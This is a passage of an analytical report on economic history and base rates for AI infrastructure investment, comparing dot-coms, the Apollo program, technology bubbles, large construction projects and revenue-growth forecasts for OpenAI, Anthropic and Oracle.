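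### How many internet startups survived

Dot-coms survived more often than most people would guess. Goldfarb, Kirsch and Miller (2006), in *Was there too little entry during the Dot Com Era*, studied business plans that founders sent to a single venture capital fund between 1998 and 2002. They left out plans that never became a working website with something for sale, and followed the other 788 internet firms through 2004. Of these, 48% were still offering their service, including firms that other companies had bought, or roughly 40% without them. The sample probably leans towards weaker startups, which would lower the survival rate.

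In a typical year about 14% of the startups closed, which was normal for a young industry. Among American car makers the rate was 15% a year in the 1900s and 18% in the 1910s. Tire makers closed at 10% a year until the shakeout of 1921, when 30% closed. Penicillin producers closed at about 6% a year. Business-to-business marketplaces fared similarly to the startups. CIO Index reports that 55% of nearly 2,000 of them were still active two years after the market bottomed in 2002.

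Dot-com startups that had raised large sums closed about as often as those that had raised nothing, and their investors did badly. Goldfarb and colleagues looked at the 138 firms that had each raised at least $3 million, $2.92 billion in total. By 2004, 69 had closed, 17 had been sold or listed for an average of $72.6 million, and 52 were still private. The 86 firms that had closed, been sold or listed together returned minus 44.5% a year. Even if all 52 private firms had later sold for the same average price, the whole group would have returned 11.1% a year, far below what venture capital usually earned.

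From this they conclude that too few firms may have entered. Investors believed that each market would have one or two winners, so a founder with a modest plan for a small toy site might see eToys and its $166 million and give up. The firms that did enter faced less competition and survived more often. Investors had adopted this belief by copying one another. A venture capitalist could see that rivals were making large bets, but not what they knew or how the bets would turn out, and after seeing enough of them could reasonably ignore his or her own doubts. Investors learned how the bets were turning out in the 1999 Christmas season, when online sales doubled or tripled but few sellers made money. They then abandoned the whole sector instead of switching to smaller companies. New commitments to internet venture funds fell from $15.1 billion in the last quarter of 1999 to $283 million in the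 third quarter of 2001.

The argument that too few firms entered is clever but has little support. Goldfarb and colleagues admit that the survival rate is their only direct evidence for it, and that comparing survival across industries is hard. A website also costs little to run once the launch money is spent, so a firm can survive for years without earning anything for its backers. The finding about investors is better supported, and it is a reason not to treat the survival of half the firms as a forecast of returns.

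### Could prices crash without foolish investors?

Pástor and Veronesi (2009), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices*, built a model in which the shares of a new industry soar and then collapse even though all investors are rational. The popular explanation for the dot-com boom is that investors were irrational.

Their economy has a large old sector and a tiny new one that uses the new technology. Nobody knows how much the technology would raise productivity if the old sector adopted it too. Investors begin by thinking that it could as easily lower productivity as raise it, and they revise their estimate as they watch the new sector's results. The old sector converts only if the estimate is high enough to pay for the conversion and for the risk of being wrong:

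estimated gain ≥ −log(1 − κ)/A + ½(γ − 1)Aσ²

Here κ is the share of capital that conversion uses up, γ measures how much people dislike risk, σ² is the remaining uncertainty about the gain, and A is larger when more time remains to enjoy the gain.

While a new technology is confined to a small sector, its failure would barely affect most people's wealth, so investors accept a low return for holding shares in that sector. If the whole economy is about to depend on the technology, a disappointment would hurt everybody at once. Investors want a higher return for bearing this systematic risk, which lowers the price they will pay for the shares.

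A share expected to make a single payment of $100 in ten years is worth $61 if investors require a return of 5% a year. Suppose good news doubles the expected payment to $200, and investors, who now think wide adoption of the technology somewhat more likely, require 6%. The price rises to $112. More good news raises the expected payment to $240 but makes wide adoption nearly certain, so investors require 12% and the price falls to $77, even though the company's prospects have improved at every step. Nobody foresaw the fall, because until the end the technology might not have been widely adopted. Historians see a regular pattern of boom and bust partly because they study the technologies that succeeded.

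Pástor and Veronesi found several of the expected signs. Between 1997 and mid-2002, the Nasdaq's beta, which measures how far it tends to move when the rest of the market moves by 1%, doubled from 1.0 to 2.0. Share prices became much more volatile in both the old and new economies. American productivity growth rose from about 1% a year in 2002 to 2.5% in 2004 and 2005, which they took as a sign that the economy had adopted the internet by 2002. They also found a similar pattern in American railroad shares before 1857.

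Gutierrez and Ready (2026), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*, reran the model with the original code and found that the crash largely depends on making the economy decide on one fixed date whether to adopt. Just before that date, a little good news can change the expected outcome from no adoption to immediate adoption, and the required return jumps. If firms can adopt whenever they like, the same news only brings adoption slightly closer. The required return then rises slowly, higher expected profits outweigh it, and prices rise throughout. Pástor and Veronesi had also tried flexible timing and reported that little changed, but they plotted the ratio of market value to book value, which can fall while the share price is still rising. Gutierrez and Ready could produce a crash with flexible timing only by choosing extreme settings.

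The 2009 model predicts a distinctive pattern in which prices fall while profits are still improving. In the dot-com data, prices and profits fell together. For AI shares, prices and profits rose together from October 2022 to December 2025, although adoption was well under way by then. This evidence comes from comparing charts rather than from a formal test, and nobody can measure how likely investors thought adoption was. Still, the profit evidence is hard to reconcile with the model, and rising beta and volatility would probably accompany any large crash.

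An earlier idea from Pástor and Veronesi survives the criticism because it concerns uncertainty about growth. Advisor Perspectives' *This is How the AI Stock Boom Plays Out* illustrates it with a share that pays a $1 dividend, for investors who require a 10% annual return. If the dividend is certain to grow by 5% a year, the share is worth $20. If growth is equally likely to be 1% or 9%, the average is still 5%, but the share is worth $55.56, the average of $11.11 at slow growth and $100 at fast growth. If the chance of fast growth falls to 40%, the price drops to $46.67. High and volatile prices can therefore be reasonable when nobody knows how fast a company will grow. This does not explain who was buying, and Goldfarb and Kirsch think novices mattered a good deal. Venture investors with less than five years in the business made 10% of venture investments in the early 1990s and 40% in 2000.

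The dispute affects how an analyst should interpret a crash in AI shares. If the 2009 model is right, the shares could fall steeply because the technology is succeeding. If Gutierrez and Ready are right, a steep fall more likely means that profits have disappointed.

### Which AI investments resemble the dot-coms

Application startups, which build products on AI models they rent from other companies, are the closest match to the dot-com companies. They own little except software, and venture capital funds most of them. The dot-com record suggests that perhaps half would last five years, a few would earn most of the returns, and large late investments would do worst.

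Model developers fit the comparison less well. Their value depends on forecasts of very fast growth, and many of their investors believe in getting big fast. But they sign long contracts for computing power. If a large developer failed, its landlords and their lenders would lose income they were counting on, whereas the failure of eToys hurt few people beyond its own investors, staff and suppliers.

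Chip suppliers resemble Cisco, and Sherwood News directly compares Nvidia with it. The suppliers' sales come from their customers' capital expenditure, so a pause in building would reduce those sales within a few quarters. High current profits give shareholders little protection, since Cisco's sales were also growing very fast until its customers stopped buying.

Data centers belong with fiber networks and power stations rather than with dot-com companies, because their owners borrow against them and recover the cost from years of rent. Amazon's recovery is a particularly poor argument for patience with data centers, because its shareholders waited ten years for it, well beyond the accounting life of AI chips.

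### Payback, surplus and losses among the dot-coms

Many startups never earned back what investors had put in. Amazon opened in 1995 and took about eight years to reach its first annual profit. Venture investors as a group did better than their reputation suggests. Goldfarb and colleagues cite a study of more than 435 venture-backed dot-coms, which found that a dollar invested between 1995 and 2000 was worth $1.80 at the end of 2001. Almost all of the gain came from a handful of investments made before 1998.

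Surplus is hard to measure because a website has no equivalent of dark fiber. The survival figures give little sign that there were too many firms, but the largest received too much money and spent it on advertising and discounts that had no residual value. Online sales kept growing, so the surplus did not sit idle until customers arrived, as the cables did.

Shareholders took most of the losses. The Nasdaq's fall erased $4.4 trillion of market value. Like Noam's figure for telecom shares, that total includes paper gains, and the two figures overlap because the index included telecom companies. Taxpayers did not have to rescue the startups. Employees also lost jobs, including many at companies that survived. Cisco alone shed 40,000 jobs between 2001 and 2003.

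## The Apollo program

The Apollo program landed twelve American astronauts on the Moon between 1969 and 1972. It had no paying customers, which railways, power companies, fiber networks and dot-coms all needed. The federal government funded it to beat the Soviet Union, which had launched the first satellite in 1957. Commentators often cite Apollo and the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, to convey how large AI spending is.

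### What Apollo cost

Older sources put the cost of Apollo between $19.4 billion and $25.4 billion. Dreier (2019), in *Reconstructing the Cost of the One Giant Leap*, used NASA's yearly budget requests, which list what the agency had contracted to spend two years earlier. He counted $20.6 billion for rockets, spacecraft and operations, and $5.2 billion for buildings, salaries and overhead, for a total of $25.8 billion from 1960 to 1973. The lower figures leave out the second group of costs, much as a data center estimate would if it counted only the chips. Two supporting programs, the Gemini flights and the robotic lunar probes, bring the total to $28 billion.

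Apollo's cost in today's money depends heavily on the conversion method. The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* gives $338 billion in 2025 dollars, using an index of aerospace prices. Dreier's *Project Apollo 1960*, the spreadsheet behind these figures, also gives the cost if the program had taken the same share of the economy in 2020, which is $717 billion. American GDP has since grown by roughly half in current dollars, so the 2026 equivalent is about $1.1 trillion. The five hyperscalers spend that much in about sixteen months at their 2026 rate.

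The usual comparison is of spending in each program's peak year. Casey and Ezzes, in *AI whiplash*, give 0.4% of GDP for the Manhattan Project in 1944, 0.7% for Apollo, and 2% for the hyperscalers' planned capex in 2026. The 2% figure is based on the plans as of February, which came to about $650 billion. The latest guidance is about $800 billion, which is closer to 2.5% of GDP.

The 0.7% is probably too high for Apollo itself. *Moonshot* (Kantor and Whalley, 2023) puts spending by all of NASA at just over 0.7% of the economy in the mid-1960s, and only about 60% of space program spending went to the Moon effort. Apollo's own peak was probably nearer 0.5%. By either figure, the hyperscalers are now spending several times as large a share of the economy as the Moon program did.

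### How the money ended

Apollo's funding rose tenfold in its first few years, according to *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo* (Dreier, 2026). Funding peaked in 1966, three years before the first landing, because designing and testing the rockets cost more than flying them. NASA had therefore always expected spending to fall. According to *American Space Programme Diminishes*, an April 1968 newspaper report (Papers Past), North American Rockwell, which built the spacecraft, had cut 3,000 jobs from its space division in a year.

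Congress also protected Apollo's funding before the first Moon landing. In the 1968 budget, it cut Apollo by less than 2%, but it cut the follow-on program that became the Skylab space station by almost half and eliminated an unmanned mission to Mars. Apollo lost this protection after the landing in July 1969. The federal budget shares below come from Kantor and Whalley, and the other figures come from Apollo Explorer's *Moonport*, an online copy of NASA's official history of the launch site.

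| Measure | Before the first landing | After it |
|---|---|---|
| NASA's budget | over $5 billion (mid-1960s) | $3.3 billion (fiscal 1971) |
| NASA's share of the federal budget | 4.4% (1966) | 1.9% (1970) |
| Apollo's research and development funds | $2.9 billion (fiscal 1967) | under $1 billion (fiscal 1971) |
| Workers at Kennedy Space Center | 26,000 (1968) | 16,235 (mid-1970) |

In September 1969 a panel that included the vice president proposed a lunar base and a landing on Mars, at a cost of up to $8 billion a year. The plan attracted little support. NASA cancelled three planned Moon missions in 1970 and wrote in its budget request for 1974 that Apollo "funding is not required".

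Vietnam, inflation and unrest in the cities competed with Apollo for money and attention, and many people found repeated landings a little boring. NASA's historians think the biggest reason support fell was that relations with the Soviet Union had improved. The United States had also plainly won the race to the Moon, and achieving that goal removed much of the reason to keep paying for the program.

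### One buyer and nothing to sell

Apollo has no payback period because it sold nothing. NASA bought rockets from its contractors and used them itself. The public got a Moon landing, some science and a political victory. People can reasonably disagree about whether these were worth the program's $28 billion cost, but sales figures cannot settle the question.

Apollo had no overbuild in the market sense either. NASA had rockets and staff left over when the government stopped wanting launches and the landings ended. In 1973 it launched Skylab on the last Saturn V to fly, the type of rocket that had carried astronauts to the Moon. But Moon rockets had no market price that could fall, and no rival company was trying to fill its own.

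Private builders near the launch site did overbuild. The space program provided over 40% of employment in Brevard County, Florida, and developers built houses and apartments for the workers. According to the Department of Housing and Urban Development's *Analysis of the Brevard County, Florida, Housing Market* (1970), 14.2% of rental homes were already vacant in February 1966, near the peak of Apollo spending, and 16.4% were vacant in November 1969. In apartment projects with federally insured mortgages, vacancies rose from 28% to 38% between January and October 1969. The federal mortgage insurer held 471 repossessed homes in the county, up from 252 fifteen months earlier.

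Taxpayers paid for Apollo, but the cutback hurt contractors, workers and nearby towns. In February 1969 a Kennedy Space Center official told a congressional subcommittee that Apollo employment had risen quickly to 300,000 and then dropped to 153,000 in 18 months. He said NASA had hired contractors instead of its own staff because such a short-lived buildup would have disrupted the civil service. The official history supports his account. Total employment at Kennedy fell by thousands in the year to mid-1970, but the number of civil servants there fell only from 2,920 to 2,880.

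According to the same history, newspapers exaggerated the distress, given that unemployment in the county never exceeded 6.5%. That figure excludes people who moved away to find work. One former NASA manager told Smithsonian Magazine that people "just left the key in the front door" and headed for Seattle or Denver. The housing figures look considerably worse than the unemployment rate, and they date from when Kennedy had made only about 2,000 of its 5,600 planned job cuts. Retirees steadied the housing market within two years, and many laid-off workers found jobs elsewhere.

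### Did the rest of the economy gain?

Apollo's defenders often justify its cost by its spillovers, meaning technologies that other industries adopted. This claim about social return is hard to test because NASA chose its contractors for their skill, and companies with promising technology might have grown quickly without NASA's help.

Kantor and Whalley got around this by using declassified CIA reports on Soviet space technology to work out what a space program needs. They used Soviet technology because NASA's own choices might have reflected what American companies were already good at. They then searched for similar language in American patents from before 1958, the year NASA was founded, to find which industries in which counties already had the right skills.

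The study followed manufacturing in 86 urban counties from 1947 to 1992. It compared places with above-average space skills with other places, before and after the space race began. It did this separately for transportation equipment and electronics, the two industries that got most of the money, and for all other industries. Suppose electronics output grew by 60% in the skilled places and 30% elsewhere, a gap of 30 percentage points. If other industries grew by 25% in the skilled places and 20% elsewhere, the skilled places had a general advantage of 5 points. The estimated effect of the space race would be the remaining 25 points.

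In the American Economic Association's *Technological spillovers* (2025), an interview with the two economists, Kantor puts the favored industries' gains in employment, capital and value added at 35% to 50%. But other industries in the same counties did not benefit, and neither did neighboring counties. Contractors grew without becoming measurably more productive. The effects were not much bigger by the early 1990s, which is evidence against the idea that spillovers from the space race were just slow to appear, as the gains from factory electrification had been.

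The published version of *Moonshot* (Kantor and Whalley, 2025) describes the program's economic effects as modest. Each dollar of NASA spending raised local output by about 30 cents, compared with 60 to 80 cents for government spending in general, according to Florida State University (2026). This estimate supersedes the 2023 draft's figure of $1.60, which was similar to the estimates the draft cited for other government programs. Neither version found anything exceptional about spending on the space race.

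Kantor's explanation is that NASA mostly combined and sped up technologies that already existed. Robert Fogel, who estimated the railroads' value, had similar doubts during the space race. In a 1966 article on railroads as an analogy for the space effort, he was skeptical that mission-driven research would produce much commercial technology.

The evidence is good but incomplete. The study covers manufacturing contractors, so it misses NASA's own laboratories, its spending at universities, and any gains in services or abroad. Comparing counties also cannot detect a benefit that reached every county equally, such as cheaper computer chips. Kantor and Whalley tried to allow for this by comparing industries nationally. They again found that the industries that supplied NASA grew without becoming more productive, but they consider this test weaker.

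Corrado, Grassi and Paolillo reach a more favorable conclusion in *Technology Spillovers from the Final Frontier*. They traced how later patents cite space patents and built a model of the whole economy around those links. In their model, aerospace innovation raised growth, particularly in the 1960s and 1970s. This method can detect ideas that spread nationwide, but it depends more on assumptions about how patents translate into growth, and it covers the aerospace sector rather than Apollo alone. The studies are consistent with some spillovers but do not support the popular view that the Moon program paid for itself many times over.

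Analysts should be careful about applying either result to AI, because NASA paid for specialized hardware with one use, while AI companies rent general-purpose computing to thousands of businesses. The railroad studies are probably a better guide to the social return on equipment that so many outsiders use.

### If governments pay for AI

The best argument for keeping Apollo in the reference class is that some AI spending may not depend on profit. Officials who believe that the United States must stay ahead of China could pay for computing power regardless of what it earns, as Congress paid for rockets. In that case, an analyst who studied only commercial booms would expect spending to stop sooner than it does.

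Direct government purchases have been small compared with private spending. In 2025 the Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Its main cloud-computing program, shared by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, has a ceiling of $9 billion through 2028. Even if the department spent the full $9 billion in one year, that would equal about 1% of the five hyperscalers' capex for 2026. Secret contracts may add to government spending, but they would have to be enormous to change this conclusion.

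Indirect government support is broader. Under a tax law passed in July 2025, American companies can deduct the full cost of new equipment in the year they start using it. At the 21% corporate tax rate, a profitable company that buys $100 of servers saves $21 of tax at once instead of over several years. This improves cash flow, but the company would have received most of the benefit eventually, and its shareholders and lenders still pay for the servers. So far, national rivalry has made it easier for companies to build AI infrastructure, but it has not made the government their main customer.

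The government could take a much larger role. If Washington spent 0.7% of GDP on AI, the share it spent on all of NASA at the peak, it would spend about $225 billion a year, little more than a quarter of what the five companies are spending in 2026. Government demand on that scale could support some builders through a downturn, but it could not replace commercial customers. Rivalry might also make a public rescue of AI investors more likely, which would change who took the losses but not whether the data centers earned back their cost.

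Apollo is most useful for judging how reliable a government would be as a customer. Congress funded the program generously while the race to the Moon was close and cut its budget quickly once the race was won, and companies that depended on NASA had few other buyers for what they made. A data center owner is better placed because it can rent the same machines to a bank or a hospital if an agency leaves, though perhaps at a lower price. A data center built to military specifications, or in a remote place for security, would be harder to rent to other customers.

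AI also has no agreed endpoint like a Moon landing, so it is harder to predict when any politically motivated spending would end. That spending could last longer than Apollo's did, or stop after an election or an improvement in relations with China. An analyst who expects governments to buy a large share of AI capacity should therefore treat that revenue as dependent on politics and check whether the contracts last as long as the loans that finance the capacity.

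## What large samples of booms, projects and companies show

The railways, power companies, fiber networks, dot-coms and Apollo are only five cases. If an analyst counts all of them except Apollo as busts, a standard 95% interval for the underlying rate of busts runs from about 38% to 96%, which rules out very little. This calculation also treats the five as a random sample, but analysts cite them mostly because they are famous.

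Researchers have collected much larger samples of technologies, construction projects and companies. The base rate from any sample depends on how the researchers defined a case and chose which ones to include. Most samples record share prices, sales or construction costs. None directly measures how long revenue took to cover an investment, so an analyst has to infer the payback period.

### Booms in new technologies

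Three research teams have counted how often new technologies produce a boom and a crash. *Two Centuries of Innovations and Stock Market Bubbles* (Sorescu, Sorescu, Armstrong and colleagues, 2018) studied the companies that brought major innovations to market. Goldfarb and Kirsch compared technologies that had bubbles with technologies that did not. Gildea's *Borrowed Time* (November 2026), as summarized by Warren and Gildea, looked at nearly 800 technologies and identified the booms that needed a physical buildout.

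| Study | One case is | Cases | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorescu and colleagues | a major innovation and its parent company's shares | 51 | 1825–2000 | 37 had bubbles (73%) |
| Goldfarb and Kirsch | a major technology, with or without a bubble | 58 | about 150 years | four factors that make bubbles likelier |
| Warren and Gildea | a boom that needed a physical buildout | about 200 | three centuries | three in four ended in a bust |

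Sorescu and colleagues define a bubble as a rapid rise in share prices followed by a decline. According to INFORMS's *A study of 175 years of stock market activity* (2018), they identified bubbles with statistical tests, where earlier researchers had mostly relied on hindsight. They found bubbles in 73% of the 51 innovations they studied, with a 95% interval of about 59% to 83%. Bubbles were larger when an innovation was more radical, when the public knew more about it, and when it could create business for other industries, as the smartphone did for app makers. AI scores high on all three.

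They also found that the parent companies' shares beat the market between the start and the end of the bubble. Suppose a company's shares rise from $100 to $300 and then fall to $160, while the market rises from $100 to $130. Someone who bought at the start has beaten the market by 30 percentage points, but someone who bought at the peak has lost 47%. Nobody can identify the start of a bubble while it is happening, so the result doesn't show that someone buying AI shares today will beat the market. It is better evidence that most of the innovations were still worth something after the crash. The companies typically sold new shares during the bubble, and sold more when the bubble was bigger.

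Goldfarb and Kirsch define "bubble" more strictly. They call any sharp rise and fall in prices a boom and bust episode, and reserve "bubble" for episodes in which inexperienced investors bought in large numbers or the arguments for buying were plainly foolish. Under this definition, investors can lose money on reasonable bets without there having been a bubble. The distinction matters for policy because a government might want to protect novices but has little reason to stop people from making reasonable bets.

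Radio and telephone shares show how hard it is to classify a single case. A share in the Radio Corporation of America, the leading radio company of its day, cost $43 in January 1926, $568 in September 1929 and $15 in 1932. Allowing for dividends, the price did not recover until the 1960s, when the company earned most of its money from television. Telephone shares are harder to classify. American Bell rose from $145 in October 1881 to $296 in March 1883, fell to $150 by the summer of 1884, and then traded at $200 to $230 until late 1889. The fall was 49%, so the telephone would count as a bust in a study that required a 40% drop but not in one that required 50%.

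The introduction to Goldfarb and Kirsch's book lists 58 technologies, while the publisher advertises 88. The number matters less than it would in the other studies, because they mainly ask what separates technologies that had a bubble from those that succeeded without one. They link bubbles to uncertainty about how a technology will make money, a simple story that investors can share, novice investors, and pure plays. The University of Maryland's *New Book Identifies Four-Factor Model for Predicting Next Crash* describes pure plays as companies whose fate depends closely on the technology. Tesla was a pure play on electric cars, but General Motors, which also made them, was not.

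Until recently, most people who wanted to own AI shares bought Amazon, Microsoft or Alphabet, which have other large businesses. That changed on November 19, 2026, when Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed on the Nasdaq. According to Global Rift's *The AI Boom Has a Payback Problem, Not a Demand Problem* (2026), it raised $81.3 billion, the most ever in a first sale of shares. The shares opened 34% above the offering price, and by the close the company was worth about $1.76 trillion. Uncertainty, a shared story and pure plays are therefore all present. Novice investors, whose presence would make a bust a bubble by Goldfarb and Kirsch's definition, are harder to detect from prices alone.

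Gildea's sample is the closest match for AI because he kept only technologies that had to be built at scale, such as British bicycles in the 1890s and American nuclear power in the 1970s. In the busts, share prices fell by a median of 58% within three years of their peak. If three in four booms end in a bust, the chance that a boom ends in a fall of more than 58% is about 38%. The cases that people usually cite were worse than the typical bust. Britain's railway index fell 64% after 1845, though it took four years, and the Nasdaq fell 78%.

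Warren and Gildea do not say in their summary how far prices had to rise to count as a boom, or fall to count as a bust. The three-in-four figure depends on both, as the telephone shows. Counting smaller rises as booms would add many mild episodes and probably lower the rate, while counting smaller falls as busts would raise it, since many volatile shares fall by a third at some point. The 58% median suggests that most of the busts were severe, but it doesn't show how many of the other fifty or so booms were followed by falls of 30% or 40%. The booms may also not be independent, because one financial crisis can end several at once, and the uncertainty would then be wider than 200 cases suggest.

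A selection rule can also make a base rate meaningless. Klement on Investing's *If people talk about a bubble, it’s unlikely to crash soon* describes a 2025 study by Stolborg and Greenwood of boom-bust shares from 1980 to 2023. To qualify, a share had to have more than doubled, be expensive relative to the company's sales or book value, and then lose at least half its value in the next 24 months. Because only shares that crashed were included, the sample cannot be used to estimate the chance that an expensive share will crash. It is useful for learning about timing, and about three-quarters of the shares had fallen by half within a year of their peak.

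### Sixteen thousand large projects

Investing too much in a technology is a separate risk from building too slowly, which can make even a well-chosen project lose money. Bent Flyvbjerg, an economic geographer, has collected records on the building side from 16,000 projects in 136 countries and more than 20 fields. *Bayes and Base Rates* (2026), by Mauboussin and Callahan, who study investing at Morgan Stanley, takes his results from *How Big Things Get Done*, which he wrote with Dan Gardner.

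Of the 16,000 projects, 47.9% came in on budget or better, 8.5% were both on budget and on time, and 0.5% met their budgets and schedules and delivered the benefits their planners had promised.

The 0.5% figure is easy to misuse because it excludes projects that opened a week late as well as those that opened five years late. A data center that filled up with paying customers three months behind schedule would count as a failure, although its owner might be very pleased. The figures also do not show how large the overruns were, and an owner can easily absorb a 3% overrun but perhaps not a 100% one.

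The popular examples, such as the Channel Tunnel, Boston's Big Dig and the Sydney Opera House, are mostly large custom projects. A hyperscaler, by contrast, builds similar halls repeatedly and can learn from each. Mauboussin and Callahan note that data center builders are moving to modular designs, which tend to do better than one-off ones. But limited access to power and specialized chips can delay a campus however well its owner manages construction. Microsoft has already cut its 2026 capex figure because suppliers delivered capacity late.

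Delay probably costs an AI campus more than it costs a bridge. Van Nieuwerburgh's 200-megawatt campus holds $5.6 billion of computing equipment. If the equipment has already been delivered and the grid connection is six months late, the equipment loses a twelfth of a six-year life, or about $470 million, before earning anything. An owner who orders the chips later avoids that loss but still pays interest on the empty building. The 8.5% figure therefore justifies adding months to any schedule in a forecast, but it is weak evidence that the data centers will be unprofitable.

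### Companies that raise their spending fastest

To see how shareholders fare when companies invest heavily, Kai Wu, who runs the investment firm Sparkline Capital, sorted American listed companies each year by how much their total assets had grown over the previous twelve months (*Surviving the AI Capex Boom*, 2025). From June 1963 to August 2025, shares in the fastest-growing fifth returned 8.4 percentage points a year less than shares in the slowest-growing fifth. Finance researchers call this the asset-growth anomaly, and Eugene Fama and Kenneth French include it in their widely used five-factor model of share returns.

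If the slow growers earned 12% a year and the fast growers 3.6%, $100 invested in each group would grow to $311 and $142, respectively, after ten years.

Assets can grow because a company buys a rival or piles up cash, so Wu repeated the exercise with capital expenditure (capex), using companies that made up 99% of the American stock market from the end of 1995 to September 2025. The fifth of companies that had raised capex fastest again had lower returns than the fifth that had raised it least or cut it. Returns generally got worse from one fifth to the next as capex growth rose, and the pattern held within each of ten industry sectors and in all three world regions he checked. The telecom bust happened in the communications sector, but the gap was larger among materials companies, so it is unlikely that fiber companies alone produced the result.

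In September 2025, Oracle had the fastest capex growth among the 100 largest American companies, at 249% in a year. Nvidia, Meta and Amazon were also in the top twelve. The five hyperscalers have since roughly doubled their combined spending. An investor who took Wu's result as a base rate would expect their shares to trail those of more cautious companies.

The result has weaknesses as a forecast for these companies. Wu gave every company the same weight, so a small manufacturer counts as much as Microsoft, and most listed companies are small. He also left out trading costs, which would be high for a portfolio rebuilt every month. Morningstar's *Why the AI Spending Spree Could Spell Trouble for Investors* reports that his firm sells two funds that follow his findings. He therefore has a financial interest in the result, though the asset-growth part is well known from other research.

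Wu's result concerns returns on shares, which differ from returns on data centers. A company's share price can fall even when a new campus is a good investment, for example if investors expect it to earn 30% a year and it earns 15%. Investors' expectations also explain how Wu's companies could lag the market while those in Sorescu and colleagues' sample beat it. Wu starts measuring after a company has raised its spending, when the price usually reflects some excitement, while Sorescu and colleagues start before the excitement begins.

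### How fast companies with billions in sales have grown

AI infrastructure will pay back only if a few companies that rent or resell computing power grow extremely fast. Mauboussin and Callahan asked how often companies of similar size had grown that fast. Their data cover American public companies from 1950 to 2024, and each case is one company over one five-year period.

In the fall of 2025, OpenAI projected revenue of $145 billion in 2029. Its 2024 revenue was $3.7 billion, so it would have to multiply by 39 in five years, or grow 108% a year compounded. Mauboussin and Callahan compared this with the growth of companies whose starting sales were between $2 billion and $5 billion in 2024 dollars. Across 18,897 periods, those companies' sales grew by an average of 7% a year. At that rate, OpenAI would have about $5.2 billion of sales in 2029.

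| Forecast | From | To | Growth a year | Starting sales of comparison companies | Periods | Periods that matched it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024–2029 | $3.7 billion | $145 billion | 108% | $2–5 billion | 18,897 | none |
| OpenAI, 2025–2030 | $13 billion | $200 billion | 73% | $10–15 billion | almost 3,700 | none |
| Oracle's cloud infrastructure business, fiscal 2025–2030 | $10 billion | $166 billion | 75% | $8–12 billion | 4,385 | none |

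Widening the class tested whether the zeros resulted from where a few boundaries happened to fall. No company with starting sales of at least $6.5 billion had matched OpenAI's later forecast in more than 16,400 periods. No company with at least $5.6 billion had matched Oracle's.

OpenAI's original forecast of 108% growth a year is about 9.5 standard deviations above the average for the $2–5 billion class, where the standard deviation was 10.6 percentage points. Growth rates do not follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, under which growth that high would essentially never happen. About 0.1% of the periods, or roughly nineteen, had growth of 55% to 60% a year, when far fewer than one would be expected under a normal distribution.

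Counting cases is more reliable, but a count of zero should not become a starting probability of zero. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, multiplies the starting probability by the strength of the evidence, so a probability that starts at zero stays there. Statisticians therefore use a small number instead. One method is to calculate how high the true probability p could be after N cases with no successes. The chance of N failures in a row is (1 − p)^N, or roughly e^(−pN), which drops to 5% when pN is about 3. The ceiling is therefore about 3/N, or 0.016% for 18,897 periods.

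That ceiling is too low because the periods overlap. The sample contains only 2,229 different companies, and one that grew slowly from 1980 to 1985 probably also grew slowly from 1981 to 1986. Counting each company once raises the ceiling to 0.13%, which is eight times as high but still tiny.

An analyst who starts at 0.1%, or odds of 1 to 999, can then adjust for what is known about OpenAI. Its sales rose about 250% in 2025, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, compared with 28 months for Instagram. If growth this fast is 100 times more likely for a company that will meet its five-year forecast than for one that won't, the odds become 100 to 999, or a probability of 9%. The 100 is an illustration and nobody can measure it well, but the calculation shows that an analyst would have to believe the evidence is ten times as strong to put the probability at 50%.

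The class itself is open to question because Mauboussin and Callahan sorted companies by size alone. Most of the 18,897 periods therefore belong to established businesses with a few billion dollars in sales, and a food company growing at 4% is a poor guide to a startup whose sales have just more than tripled. A better class would contain only companies that had reached $3.7 billion within a few years of their first sale, but very few such companies exist, and a rate calculated from six or seven of them would have the same problem as one calculated from the five famous booms.

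Oracle's forecast differs from the others because signed customer contracts supported it. Mauboussin and Callahan think the contracts justify giving it a higher probability than the base rate. They also warn that a customer may not be able to pay, and that Oracle must first raise the money and finish the buildings. Their caution that growth creates value only when the return on investment exceeds the cost of capital applies to all of these forecasts. Press reports they cite put OpenAI's free cash flow at minus $9 billion in 2025 and an expected minus $17 billion in 2026.

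### How forecasts of AI revenue have turned out

So far the companies have grown far faster than the base rates suggested. Anthropic reported in a November 2026 securities filing that its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. The earlier figure is equivalent to $5.6 billion a year, just above the sales range of the companies Mauboussin and Callahan compared with OpenAI. If Anthropic's revenue stayed flat for the next four years, its growth would still average 65% a year over five years. No company of its starting size has ever sustained 75% a year for that long, and Anthropic would beat that rate if its revenue grew by more than 35% in total by the third quarter of 2030.

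An outcome that never occurred in a sample of thousands can therefore still be possible. Anthropic has already achieved most of the growth that the historical record suggested it could not, though it has not yet completed the five years, and its revenue could still shrink after multiplying by twelve.

OpenAI also appears to be ahead of its forecast, judging from combined figures. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic together had $100 billion of annualized revenue (current monthly revenue times twelve) by July. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was 47% above the second quarter's, so it earned about $11.6 billion in the second quarter, or $46 billion annualized. Todd puts Anthropic's annualized revenue at about $65 billion in September. Its July figure was probably between those two, which leaves $35 billion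 to $54 billion for OpenAI.

OpenAI's revenue needs to grow by 83% a year to rise from $13 billion in 2025 to $145 billion in 2029, which implies about $24 billion in 2026. An annual rate of at least $35 billion in mid-2026 is well above that. Revenue would now need to grow by roughly 40% to 60% a year until 2029, which is still very fast for a company of its size but no longer looks absurd.

Oracle's forecast will take longer to test. If its cloud infrastructure business grows at a steady 75% a year, revenue would reach about $31 billion in the year to May 2027, leaving $135 billion of the planned $156 billion increase for the following three years. Good results in 2026 would be consistent with the forecast, but also with growth stopping in 2028. Oracle's capex has already exceeded its guidance, so the plan's costs are coming before most of its revenue.

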